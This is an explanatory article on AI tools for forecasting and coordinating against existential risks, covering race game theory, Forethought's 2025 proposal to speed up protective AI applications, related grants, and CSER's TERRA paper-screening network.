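# AI tools for anticipating existential risks and coordinating those who work on them

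## What the tools are meant to do and for whom

AI tools for existential risk are computer programs that help people see a catastrophe coming and agree on what to do about it. Some already screen research papers, scan the news, forecast events or draft statements that a divided group can accept. Others, such as AI inspectors for international agreements, are still mostly proposals. Epistemic tools help people find out what is true or likely, while coordination tools help several parties reach, keep or check an agreement. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues for building such programs early and adds a third group for particular dangers, such as new pandemic pathogens.

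### What counts as an existential risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential. Bostrom lists three classes of existential risk besides extinction. Humanity might survive but stagnate permanently, reach its full technological powers in a bad form that can't be fixed, or reach them in a good form and later ruin its prospects.

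Existential risks include more than extinction because some other outcomes seem about as bad. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples: a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a worldwide dictatorship that technology makes permanent. Greaves also points out that somebody writing just after such a takeover could not know for certain that it would last. Philosophers disagree about how bad early extinction would be, or whether it would be bad at all, though many of the doubters would still count permanent tyranny as a catastrophe.

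Bostrom reports that people who have studied existential risk typically put the total for this century at 10 to 20%, though such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment.

### Who would use the tools

An existential-risk actor is a body whose decisions raise or lower an existential risk, or that works to reduce one. These bodies have little in common.

A five-person research group studying engineered pandemics doesn't have time to read the thousands of papers a year that might bear on its subject, so it needs to find the few dozen that do. A funder has to choose between, say, a laboratory-safety project and a study of food supply after a nuclear war, years before either can show results. It wants comparable estimates of what each might achieve.

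An AI company knows more about its own models than outsiders do, but much less about its rivals' unreleased models. It could slow down immediately, though it would lose something by doing so. It has no way to know that its rivals would slow down too. The law may also be an obstacle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

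Governments can compel action and spend money. They need warnings early enough to act on, with reasons that ministers can still defend if the catastrophe doesn't happen. They also pay attention to what other governments do. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

A treaty body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has only the powers that its members grant. It must establish whether members keep their promises without learning the military or commercial secrets they have a right to keep. Wrongly accusing a member of cheating may destroy the treaty, a more serious consequence than the afternoon a research group loses by following a false lead.

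### Dangers that people miss or misjudge

New technologies bring threats that humanity has no record of surviving, so past experience gives little guidance. Calculation is also of limited help because, as Bostrom observes, when an analysis gives an extremely low chance of disaster, the chance that the analysis contains a fatal flaw may be much higher than that estimate.

Suppose a team calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that one such calculation in a thousand is badly wrong, and that the true chance in those cases is one in a hundred. The possibility of error then adds about ten in a million to the risk, making the total about eleven times what the team reported. An epistemic tool could help catch such errors by finding an overlooked paper, rechecking the calculation or supplying a second estimate.

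### Dangers that people see and race towards anyway

A danger that everybody understands can still go unaddressed, because each party does better by leaving restraint to others. In a made-up example, two companies compete for a market worth 100, and faster development raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy both.

If both go slowly, they split the market and face a 10% chance of catastrophe, so each expects 0.9 × 50 = 45. If one races alone, it takes 80 of the 100, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 25%, so the racer expects 60 and its rival 15. If both race, they split the market again, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 40%, so each expects 30. In the table, company A's payoff comes first.

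| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 45, 45 | 15, 60 |
| **A races** | 60, 15 | 30, 30 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 60 by racing and 45 by going slowly. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 15 by going slowly. So A races, B reasons the same way, and both end with 30 when they could have had 45. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though both companies know every probability involved. The table leaves out everyone else, who would face the same 40% chance of catastrophe and get no share of the market.

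*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses letters instead of numbers in such a table and examines when restraint is the better choice, given a probability *p* that the other company shows restraint too. With the figures above, going slowly is worth 45*p* + 15(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 60*p* + 30(1 − *p*). Racing is worth 15 more whatever *p* is, so A would race even against a rival it trusted completely. Restraint becomes the better choice only if the payoffs change. A penalty of more than 15 for racing would be enough, provided somebody can tell who raced.

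Greater danger changes the payoffs as well. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% when one company races and 70% when both do. A lone racer now expects a payoff of 40, its slow rival 10, and two racers 15 each. Going slowly is now A's better choice if A thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In this example, though, the same race can be either game, depending on how dangerous the companies believe it to be. An epistemic tool might therefore also help with coordination, because two companies that both accept the higher risk figures would find it easier to cooperate than two that believe the lower ones.

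*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a fuller model, where two firms can adjust their speed at every moment while safety advances at a fixed rate. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its behavior alone. At low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at intermediate risk both racing and restraint are, and at high risk only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

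Some races pose no dilemma, because both players do better by being unsafe than by both playing safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two players who always choose the unsafe option have an expected payoff of 68 each, compared with 59 each for two who always play safe, ignoring the risk of losing everything. The safe pair does better only if that risk exceeds about 13%.

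*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much rivalry speeds up AI development. In the model, three racing companies need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months, while one company's restraint alone achieves much less. However, Gan takes the 18 months from a published scenario and sets the strength of the rivalry so that the companies choose that pace. The comparison therefore shows what would follow if companies raced that hard, but it gives no evidence that they do.

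People inside the industry describe their own position in these terms. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Two months later, Amodei committed Anthropic, on its own, to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. He left limits on the rate of progress to a later step that requires the whole industry, and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed writing speed limits into law. A company in the payoff table would behave in much the same way, acting alone where that loses it little ground in the race and asking for a common rule on the rest.

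### Risk reduction as collective intelligence

Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, find the prisoner's dilemma too narrow a model of coordination. They object that it usually assumes a few parties with fixed rules, while the hard cases involve many kinds of people whose ways of dealing with each other change, and that it draws attention to how groups fail rather than what they do well. They propose treating the reduction of global catastrophic risk, which includes worldwide disasters short of the existential, as a problem of collective intelligence, that is, of how a group can process information scattered among its members to reach common goals.

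A school of fish can follow a temperature gradient that no single fish can sense. A prediction market, where people bet on future events, does something comparable through its prices. Yang and Sandberg argue that almost every catastrophe, whatever its cause, tests this collective ability in human groups, so improving it protects against many dangers at once. They compare it to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps against both gusts of wind and wobbles.

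Their evidence comes mostly from experiments on small groups. Across tasks as different as brainstorming, negotiation and mathematics, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in how well groups did, about what general intelligence explains for individuals. Members' own IQ mattered much less than how they interacted, for instance whether they spoke in roughly equal turns. Varied knowledge also helped. Letting members influence each other sometimes helped, but sometimes it ruined the result because people who copy one another stop contributing independent information.

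On a larger scale, the atmospheric scientists Crutzen, Rowland and Molina documented the loss of ozone and persisted until scientific societies and international organisations reacted. In a contest to find ten weather balloons placed around the United States, the winning team found them all in less than nine hours by rewarding people for recruiting other searchers as well as for finding balloons.

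None of these findings come from a group facing a threat to civilisation, and Yang and Sandberg ask for research on whether the findings carry over to urgent, high-stakes situations. They mention groups that mix people with AI systems only as a promising direction whose design remains underexplored. They also see conflicting goals as a source of strength when they are combined in the right way, and again use fish as their example. But fish in a school all lose by swimming into a predator, whereas the two companies in the payoff table race even though they already share all their information. The collective-intelligence argument therefore supports epistemic tools better than coordination tools, which have to deal with parties who already understand each other perfectly well.

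### How the tools work and how testers score them

Most of the tools run on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can read, reason about and write it. By itself, the model answers from its training and what the user types. A harness is the program around the model. It might let the model search the news, make it list reasons on both sides before it gives a number, or put the same question to it ten times and take the middle answer. Forethought uses the word "scaffolding" for much the same thing. Two tools that use the same model can perform quite differently, so a test result applies to the combination of model and harness.

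Five measures recur in the tests.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not; lower is better | A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens, 0.64 if it does not |
| Calibration | Match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen | Of 100 events given a 70% chance, about 70 happen |
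| Base rate | How often events of a given kind have happened in the past | A river that flooded in 5 of the last 100 years has a base rate of 5% a year |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are relevant | A tool flags 80 papers, of which 40 are relevant: 50% |
| Recall | Share of relevant items that the tool flags | There were 50 relevant papers and the tool flagged 40 of them: 80% |

A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is a useful baseline. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. A forecaster who gives a river a 5% chance of flooding every year may be perfectly calibrated without ever indicating which year people should prepare for a flood.

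The Brier score barely separates a forecaster who knows the risk of a rare disaster from one who denies it. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always says 1% will average 0.0099 in the long run, while one who always says it is impossible will average 0.0100. For human extinction, forecasters also have no base rate to start from.

Raising a tool's precision usually lowers its recall, and the right balance depends on who uses the tool. Five researchers with no time to spare may prefer a short list that misses a few papers. A government office that watches for outbreaks may accept many false alarms rather than miss an outbreak.

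### Four questions for every tool

A good score settles less than it seems to. Four questions apply to every tool of this kind:

1. Does the tool perform its task?
2. Do the intended actors use it?
3. Has it changed a decision?
4. Did the change reduce risk?

If an AI forecaster built for a funder has an excellent Brier score on last year's elections, it performs its task well, at least for elections. The funder's staff may still never open it, or may read its forecasts and make the same grants they would have made anyway. The only way to find out whether the forecasts change their grants is to compare the choices staff make with and without them. Staff could write down their choice before they see the forecast and again afterwards, or half of them could work without it.

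It is far harder to establish whether a changed decision reduced risk. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented. Even for a disaster that can recur, it would take centuries of records to notice that its yearly chance had fallen from 1% to 0.5%, and after an extinction nobody would be left to keep records. Evaluators have to rely on steps they can observe, such as a laboratory tightening its procedures or a company delaying a release, and argue that those steps reduce risk. They also have to allow for decisions that increase it. For example, an AI company that sees an accurate forecast that a rival will overtake it in six months could well decide to race.

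## Forethought's proposal to build protective AI tools early

Companies also want good forecasts and quick deals, so many of these tools will probably appear even without help from people concerned with existential risk. In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in Forethought's proposal that people who worry about catastrophe should try to get the most protective tools built sooner than they otherwise would be. They think even a few months could make a large difference.

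### Three groups of applications

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort applications by which step they would help with. People have to see a danger and find a strategy for it, then agree on the strategy, then carry it out.

Forethought's list of epistemic applications includes AI for philosophy as well as more obvious tools such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers. Forethought worries that humanity could make a catastrophic moral mistake without noticing, or could build extremely capable AI systems on bad philosophical foundations.

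Coordination-enabling applications help people agree. An automated negotiator might find a deal that every side prefers to racing, and an automated inspector might check compliance with a treaty without leaking the data it inspects. Forethought's proposal also lists tools for structured transparency, which let an outsider learn one agreed fact from private data and nothing else, for instance that a laboratory isn't making weapons. A commenter suggested adding very accurate lie detectors, which might let the United States and China believe each other's promises about advanced AI.

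Each risk-targeted application addresses one danger directly. AI systems could do some of the research on keeping AI under human control, and with enough automation, a problem that looks impossible to solve in time might be solved by paying for enough computing power. AI could also improve information security, which would make powerful models harder to steal. If fewer parties held such models, fewer would have to agree to a slowdown. In biology, screening systems could stop people from making new pandemic viruses, and surveillance systems could detect an outbreak early enough to contain it.

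Forethought doesn't treat these groups as definitive. An AI system that raises crop yields would fit none of them, but it might lower existential risk if hunger leads to war and war leads to a worse catastrophe.

### Four ways to speed up an application

Basic learning algorithms serve every application alike, so working on them does little to favour any one. Forethought thinks people can favour an application by working on almost everything else that goes into it.

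The proposal begins with data, because a model improves at a task when it has good examples to learn from and some way to tell good work from bad. Someone who wants AI to catch bad decisions could collect records of mistakes people have already identified. Research groups could keep and share working notes that show how they reached their results. A benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) gives developers a target and lets a system practise without human supervision. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could improve by playing against itself because every game has a clear winner. Negotiation has no such scoring rule, so Forethought suggests writing one. Ideally the benchmark would be narrow, because training a model to do well on one test can also improve it in ways nobody intended.

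A better harness or some further training can considerably improve an existing model's performance, but the next model may make that work pointless. Forethought accepts this but thinks the work can still be worthwhile if the improvement comes at a critical moment, or if the improved system produces data that remain useful afterwards.

Computing power will matter more as AI systems take over research. Today an AI company has to reassign people to change its research priorities. If AI systems do most of the work, the company could reassign part of its computing budget instead. Persuading the people who will control such budgets, in companies and governments, is therefore one way to speed up the development of an application.

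The last way, removing barriers to adoption, has little to do with AI. A tool that works may go unused because it is clumsy, nobody trusts the organisation behind it, or it lacks the privacy protection its users need. Somebody could fix the interface, build a reputation for the tool, or prepare a ministry to adopt it as soon as it is ready.

The best method depends on what is holding the application back and how much time is left. Indirect methods sometimes work better. For example, if an application lacks good data, a prize for better benchmarks may achieve more than collecting the data by hand.

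### The argument and an invented example

The case for starting now rests on four premises:

1. Some AI applications would lower existential risk.
2. People can make particular applications arrive earlier than they otherwise would.
3. When AI improves quickly, a small change in timing can matter a lot.
4. One group can do this without getting everybody else to agree.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt conclude that many more people in the existential-risk field should work on such applications, and that "perhaps around 30%" of the field should already have been doing so in 2025.

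An invented example shows how the third premise works. Suppose AI will give people a dangerous new capability 24 months from now, and the countermeasure will arrive three months later. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a month in between, the total risk over those three months is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. A team that speeds up the countermeasure by at least three months eliminates this exposure and lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points.

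This assumes that everybody starts using the countermeasure the day it arrives. If adoption takes six months, the numbers change:

| Invented case | Danger arrives | Countermeasure in use | Months of exposure | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant adoption, no speed-up | 24 | 27 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Instant adoption, four-month speed-up | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0% |
| Six months to adopt, no speed-up | 24 | 33 | 9 | 8.6% |
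| Six months to adopt, four-month speed-up | 24 | 29 | 5 | 4.9% |

With slow adoption, the full four-month speed-up counts, and the risk falls by 3.7 points. A campaign that shortened adoption from six months to two would reduce the risk by the same amount without improving the tool. That is a good reason to take the dull work on interfaces and institutions as seriously as the work on models.

The example's assumptions favor the proposal. It assumes the countermeasure works perfectly. With instant adoption, one that only halved the monthly risk would avert about 1.5 points of risk. If the countermeasure was going to arrive in month 20 anyway, speeding it up would avert none. Nobody knows these dates, so a team has to guess which countermeasures would otherwise arrive too late.

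The first premise also needs more support than it gets. Forethought explains how each application might lower risk but cites no case where one has. It also warns that some coordination tools could raise risk, for instance by helping a small group seize power. In a comment on the proposal, another reader worried about depending on unreliable AI systems. If the AI that guards against a dangerous system shares that system's flaws, both may fail at once. A countermeasure that arrives on time would then protect people less than the table suggests.

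### Whether markets would build the tools anyway

An economist might object that if a tool is valuable, somebody will build it for profit. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. When a charity pays for a forecasting tool, a company that was about to build one may drop its own project, so the world gains little. Once AI makes programming very cheap, anybody could copy the charity's work for a fraction of what it spent.

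Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that all three effects are real but argues that they take time. If the market needs a year or two to adjust, a temporary lead could still cover the dangerous months in the example. A charity can also choose applications that few customers would pay for, or work that will be automated late, such as anything that requires human participants or slow biological experiments. The market can also help, because a successful demonstration will sometimes bring companies in.

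Forethought finds it hard to imagine bringing an important AI application forward by decades. It suggests that commercially obvious applications might be sped up by only weeks or a few months, and neglected ones by many months or even years. These are guesses that aren't based on any past case of a deliberate speed-up.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people in the field post, thought the share of the field that should focus on such tools was closer to 5% than 30%. The reader expected companies to build most epistemic and coordination tools by default, because politicians and business leaders would love better predictions and negotiation software would be valuable for corporate mergers. The reader thought the field should concentrate on automating research into AI safety, governance and strategy, because companies have less incentive to pay for that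 work and the field has the most relevant notes and drafts to train on.

In reply, one of the proposal's two authors agreed that epistemic and coordination tools will find a market eventually, but said that the aim was always to get them earlier, and that the versions that matter most for catastrophic risk are unlikely to be the most profitable. The author added that, by the same reasoning, safety research should also happen by default, because whoever is winning the AI race has an obvious interest in it.

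This last point shows that the reader's test doesn't clearly favour safety research. It also makes the general worry about markets harder to dismiss, because it suggests that every application has someone who wants it. I expect the answer to differ from tool to tool, because businesses have long paid for forecasts, while a treaty inspector has hardly any possible customers besides governments.

### Whether the next model makes the work obsolete

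Forethought warns that the tools it proposes could become obsolete, as older translation programs did when deep learning, the method behind today's AI, produced better ones. A team could spend a year building a harness, only for a new model to do the job without one.

Forethought recommends focusing on the near future, which is easier to predict, or working on things that outlast a particular model, such as good datasets. It also advises people to put off tasks that AI will soon do cheaply and spend the time on something else. They might plan for methods that used to take too much labour, such as a database that identifies which parts of an organisation's strategy need rethinking whenever a new finding comes in.

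Short-lived improvements can lose their advantage before a danger arrives, however. In the invented example, suppose a harness gives people a better countermeasure in month 12, and ordinary models catch up in month 18. When the danger arrives in month 24, the harness will have made no difference unless its early users gained data or habits that they kept. Quick improvements therefore suit dangers that are already close, while datasets and well-prepared institutions look like safer investments for more distant ones.

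### Whether the work speeds up AI in general

Some people in the field think faster AI progress is the main danger, because it leaves less time to prepare. They may see an effort to build AI tools sooner as adding to that danger.

Forethought expects tools far from the core of AI research, such as automated negotiators, to have a very small effect on the pace of AI progress. Such tools might add to the excitement about AI and attract investment, but they would also draw talented people away from other AI work. Automated research is a harder case, because methods that automate safety research may also help automate other research. For these tools, Forethought would compare the benefit of having the tool early with the benefit of the extra time the world would have without it.

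In the invented example, suppose the work that moves the countermeasure from month 27 to month 23 also moves the dangerous capability from month 24 to month 22. One month of exposure remains, so the risk falls by 2 points instead of 3. If the capability moves to month 20, three months of exposure remain and the risk does not fall at all. This calculation still leaves out what others, such as lawmakers, could have done with the lost months.

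So the reply works well for negotiators and inspectors, but much less well for automated safety research, which the reader with the 5% estimate wanted to put first. Forethought names no application whose benefit clearly exceeds the harm from faster progress. It claims only that, however much somebody dislikes faster progress, a tool will be worth building in some circumstances.

### What one group can do alone

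When one company slows down alone, its rivals can carry on, and it takes only one of them to make the breakthrough. But someone who wants to build a useful tool can start without waiting for others to cooperate. According to Forethought, they will also meet less opposition, since nearly everyone welcomes a beneficial application, while many people have reasons to resist a delay.

One group can build a tool alone, but using it may require the cooperation of others. A research group can adopt a literature-screening program on its own. An AI treaty inspector is useless until the countries it would inspect grant it access, and an automated mediator needs at least two parties who will accept it. Redirecting a company's computing budget requires the company's consent. Groups therefore have the most freedom to act alone with epistemic tools. One group can't make governments want a coordination tool,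 but it can have a working prototype ready, which may save valuable months if they ever do.

### The 30% figure

Forethought argues for moving so many people partly because those who build AI tools may end up directing far more intellectual work than they could do themselves, and because few people have explored the area. Tool builders can also work in parallel, whereas people in policy compete for influence over a small number of decisions. Policy work may also lose some of its value if AI advances faster than governments can respond. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think more than half of the field could reasonably work on related projects by the time the applications are important.

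The four premises don't establish what share of the field should do this work. They could all be true and the right figure could still be 5% rather than 30%. In an imaginary field of 1,000 people, that is the difference between 50 people and 300. Choosing between them requires knowing what the extra 250 people would do instead, and how much the three-hundredth toolmaker adds after the first 299. The premises make a good case that somebody should do this work, but a weaker one for moving nearly a third of the field into it.

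### Differential technological development and defensive acceleration

The proposal applies the older idea of differential technological development to AI. This means changing the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up those that reduce risk, slowing down those that increase it, or both. In the invented example, the team changed when the countermeasure arrived but not when the danger did. Defensive acceleration (def/acc) is a related programme of speeding up technologies that protect society.

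Forethought describes its proposal as a special case of both differential technological development and defensive acceleration (def/acc). The proposal covers only AI, which makes it narrower than either. It is also limited to speeding up protective technology, while differential technological development includes slowing down dangerous technology. It concentrates on existential risks, whereas def/acc aims to defend society more broadly. Forethought would keep some work on slowing down dangerous developments, but considers it less promising and less neglected.

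The proposal also distinguishes speeding up particular applications from trying to change how developers build AI. For example, people could favour agents that consist of a language model in a harness, whose steps are fairly easy to follow, over agents that developers train as a single piece. The effects of such a change could last longer, because later systems build on earlier ones. But rich companies largely decide which methods get used, and promoting one method may speed up AI as a whole more than working on a single application would.

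### The design sketches of 2026

In 2026 Forethought helped produce *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series on nineteen possible tools. Five would improve public discussion: community notes on any content, highlighting of misleading rhetoric, track records for people who make claims, tests of AI systems for bias and manipulation, and a way to trace where a claim came from. Another five would help individuals: recommender systems that serve their users' long-term wishes, personalised learning, automatic briefings, coaching for reflection, and warnings before a decision the user may regret. Three are for strategic awareness: forecasts on request, scenario planning, and automated analysis of public sources. The other six are for coordination: fast group facilitation, automated negotiation, cheap arbitration, introductions between people who ought to know each other, structured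 transparency for holding institutions to account, and confidential monitoring of agreements.

The series does not include the risk-targeted group of tools from 2025, and many of its tools are for the general public. The hope is that people who reason and cooperate better will make fewer mistakes of any kind with advanced AI. This would reduce risk less directly than a system that screens for pandemic viruses, and it would be harder to tell whether it had worked. The series presents the tools as early sketches meant to encourage builders, who may well make something quite different.

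### Fellowships, grants and what came of them

The Future of Life Foundation, an incubator for new projects, ran the *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* to get such tools started. It told applicants that the programme "could be decisive in averting existential risk". The twelve-week fellowship, from 14 July to 3 October 2025, offered researchers and builders expert guidance and stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 to develop pilot projects in epistemics and coordination. Forethought acknowledges that the foundation had also supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the proposal, so the fellowship doesn't show that the argument had persuaded outsiders.

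Several of the fellows' projects have continued, in several cases with the foundation's support, according to a reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter written no later than February 2026. The foundation was still unsure then about running more fellowships. The reply doesn't include project names or user numbers. The foundation's continued support suggests that it found the prototypes promising, but doesn't show whether any research group or government relies on one.

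The same reader had asked whether people would trust the models not to be subtly biased. According to the reply, distrust may indeed still be holding some applications back, and tests for bias and manipulation could help. The reader answered that even if a tool were perfectly fair, half of the people the projects want to reach might think it leans left and the other half that it leans right. Tests may not solve this problem. The reader therefore wanted a separate language model for all these projects, with all its training data open to inspection.

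Other funders offer grants and prizes. *Request for proposals AI for forecasting and sound reasoning* describes planned grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years, with proposals accepted until at least 30 January 2026. It focuses mainly on forecasts that require judgment because large structured datasets can't settle the question, as is the case for most questions about existential risk. *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, by Sourbut and Jacobson, reports that the Future of Life Foundation has set aside about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to build trustworthy knowledge bases. Individual prizes range from $5,000 to $50,000.

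Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists projects that received small grants of $1,000 to $10,000 and 90 days to produce a prototype. One is a program that finds gaps in an argument and suggests repairs, and another is a writing tool that keeps its users from relying too much on AI. The programme had backed more than 100 projects by the time the institute published *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*. Grantees showed benchmarks, classifiers and a new encyclopedia at a later demonstration day, described in the institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more*. A new incubator called Surplus supports software projects in AI safety and effective altruism, and its founder discusses it in Chen's *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*.

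The fellowship covered both epistemic and coordination tools, but the grants and prizes go mostly to forecasting, reasoning and fact-finding, where a small team can build something in 90 days and try it on willing users. The reader with the 5% estimate expected companies to build these tools anyway. Tools for treaty inspection, which have the fewest customers, have attracted much less of this money.

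## Finding relevant research by machine, as TERRA does

The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) is a partly automated search for academic papers about existential risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge built it in 2017 and 2018, before language models could do this kind of work. It is meant for people like the five researchers with thousands of papers to read. They can use its results without anyone else's consent.

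A systematic review tries to gather all the available evidence on a question under rules stated in advance. Somebody has to read the title and abstract of every search result and decide whether the paper belongs. This takes especially long for existential risk, because relevant work comes from fields as far apart as ecology, computer science and philosophy. In *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2020) explain how TERRA divides the reading between volunteers and a machine.

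### How TERRA sorts papers

TERRA starts with a keyword search of Scopus, a large database of academic publications. The keywords include "human extinction", "global catastrophe" and "doomsday". The team took its first keywords from an older bibliography, checked which entries the search had missed, and added words that would find them.

Volunteers then read the titles and abstracts in random order and mark each paper as relevant or irrelevant. CSER's instructions define a catastrophic risk as one that would kill at least about 10 million people, and an existential risk as one that would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. To be relevant, a paper must be explicitly about one of these risks. For example, a paper estimating the probability of an asteroid strike that kills everybody is relevant, but a paper about the geological traces of a past strike is not.

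TERRA uses these judgements to train a small neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the examples. It trains the network on four fifths of the judged papers and tests it on the rest. The network takes the first 200 words of an abstract, turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its relationship to the other words, and combines these numbers into a probability that the paper is relevant. Papers with a probability above a chosen cut-off go on a list.

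Every month, TERRA repeats the search for new publications and emails the papers its network selects to the volunteers. A paper enters the public bibliography only after at least one person has judged it. CSER's *About* explains that the centre doesn't rely on a search engine because the ranking method is secret and may give different people different results, so nobody can check or repeat the search.

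### The first ten months

By 31 August 2018, 51 people had screened 10,001 of the 12,635 publications in the database. At least one person judged 2,313 of them (23%) relevant.

The assessors often disagreed. Of the 5,961 papers that at least two people read, 1,722 got at least one vote for relevance, but only 628 (11%) got two. Agreement on those 1,722 papers averaged 56%, on a scale where two people who disagree score 50%. Agreement across all 5,961 papers was 87%, but this higher figure comes mostly from the 4,239 papers that everybody rejected:

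(4,239 × 100% + 1,722 × 56%) ÷ 5,961 ≈ 87%

So the volunteers could easily agree on which papers were irrelevant, but not on which were relevant. This limits what any test of TERRA can show, because a "truly relevant" paper in its results is one that human assessors called relevant, and another assessor might well have rejected it.

### What higher recall costs

CSER offers the network's predictions at three cut-offs, which aim to catch 50%, 75% or 95% of the relevant papers. A lower cut-off catches more of them but lets in more irrelevant ones. CSER's *Machine Learning* gives an example from one run:

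| Setting | Recall in the test | Precision in the test | Papers on the list | Probably relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low recall | 50% | 51% | 182 | 93 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 597 | 197 |
| High recall | 95% | 24% | 1,278 | 307 |

With the high-recall setting, the network predicts that 1,278 papers are relevant. Its precision in the test was about 24%, so about 307 of them are probably relevant, and readers would spend time on about 971 that are not.

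On the shortest list, a reader goes through about two abstracts for each relevant paper. The medium setting adds 415 abstracts and about 104 relevant papers, or four abstracts for each extra find. The high setting adds another 681 abstracts and about 110 relevant papers, or more than six abstracts for each. At a minute per abstract, the three lists take roughly 3, 10 and 21 hours to read. The shortest may be enough for a funder who wants a quick overview, but somebody who intends to claim that no study has examined a particular danger should read the longest.

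The last column of the table is less certain than it looks. If 93 papers are half of the relevant ones, there are 186 in total, but if 307 papers are 95% of them, there are about 322. Both totals are for the same set of unread papers, so the test results can't all hold for it. CSER warns that the network probably won't perform identically on new papers. Volunteers could estimate how many relevant papers it misses by reading a random sample of those it rejects.

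Even so, the network can save a lot of work. In an August 2018 run, Shackelford and colleagues had 2,758 unread papers, and the high-recall setting put 1,258 of them on the list. Volunteers could skip the other 54% and, if the test results held, miss only about 4% of the relevant papers. Earlier studies of similar software found savings of 30 to 70%. The time saved is probably smaller, because many irrelevant papers take only seconds to reject.

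The task is also getting harder. The number of search results has been growing exponentially, while the share that assessors judge relevant has been falling. Suppose a network catches 95% of relevant papers and wrongly lists 40% of the others. If 11% of the papers are relevant, its precision is about 23%. If the share falls to 5.5%, precision drops to 12%, even though the network's error rates are the same.

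### What the network inherits from its assessors

TERRA's network learns what counts as relevant to existential risk only from its training examples. CSER has found that volunteers can be too permissive, especially at first, because they don't want to exclude a paper that somebody else might find relevant. The centre has clarified its instructions and removed some of the resulting false positives by hand.

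The instructions also determine which risks count. CSER lists fifteen categories of risk but concentrates on ten, leaving aside five that include totalitarianism and toxic pollution. Bostrom's definition would include a permanent worldwide tyranny even if civilisation kept running, whereas TERRA's covers only extinction or collapse. TERRA is therefore likely to miss some research on how a dictatorship could become permanent.

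Agreement was highest on biotechnology, at 74%, and also above average on artificial intelligence, climate change, natural pandemics and dangers from space. It was no higher than average on war, ecosystem failure or the breakdown of technical systems such as the electricity grid. Shackelford and colleagues worry that the field could marginalise these less distinctive risks, but they add that the distinctive ones may simply be bigger, or that the volunteers may not represent the field. A network trained on inconsistent labels will probably also make more mistakes on the less distinctive risks.

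The rule that a paper must be explicitly about a global catastrophe is a more serious problem for anyone hoping for early warning. A virologist's paper on how to make a virus spread more easily may never mention extinction, so the keyword search would probably miss it. If the search did find it, the instructions would still exclude it. TERRA finds the literature of the field that studies global catastrophes, so it may miss a new danger that first appears elsewhere.

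Some of the field's own writing is also missing. Scopus has few books, and Sundaram and Mani (2025) observe in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* that much of the field's work appears in reports, shared documents and forum posts that a standard search would miss. Their observation is anecdotal, but it fits a field in which a forum reader's comments can be as useful as a journal article.

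### Whether TERRA is still running

It is unclear whether the TERRA network is still screening papers in October 2026. CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* lists 17 updates between July 2019 and January 2021, and none after that. They recommended 128 publications in all, or seven or eight per update, few enough for even a very busy group to keep up with. On the project's undated home page, *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, CSER promises monthly updates "to today", but the map of the literature linked there dates from March 2020. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2024), in a reprint of the original paper, write that CSER was still maintaining and updating TERRA that year.

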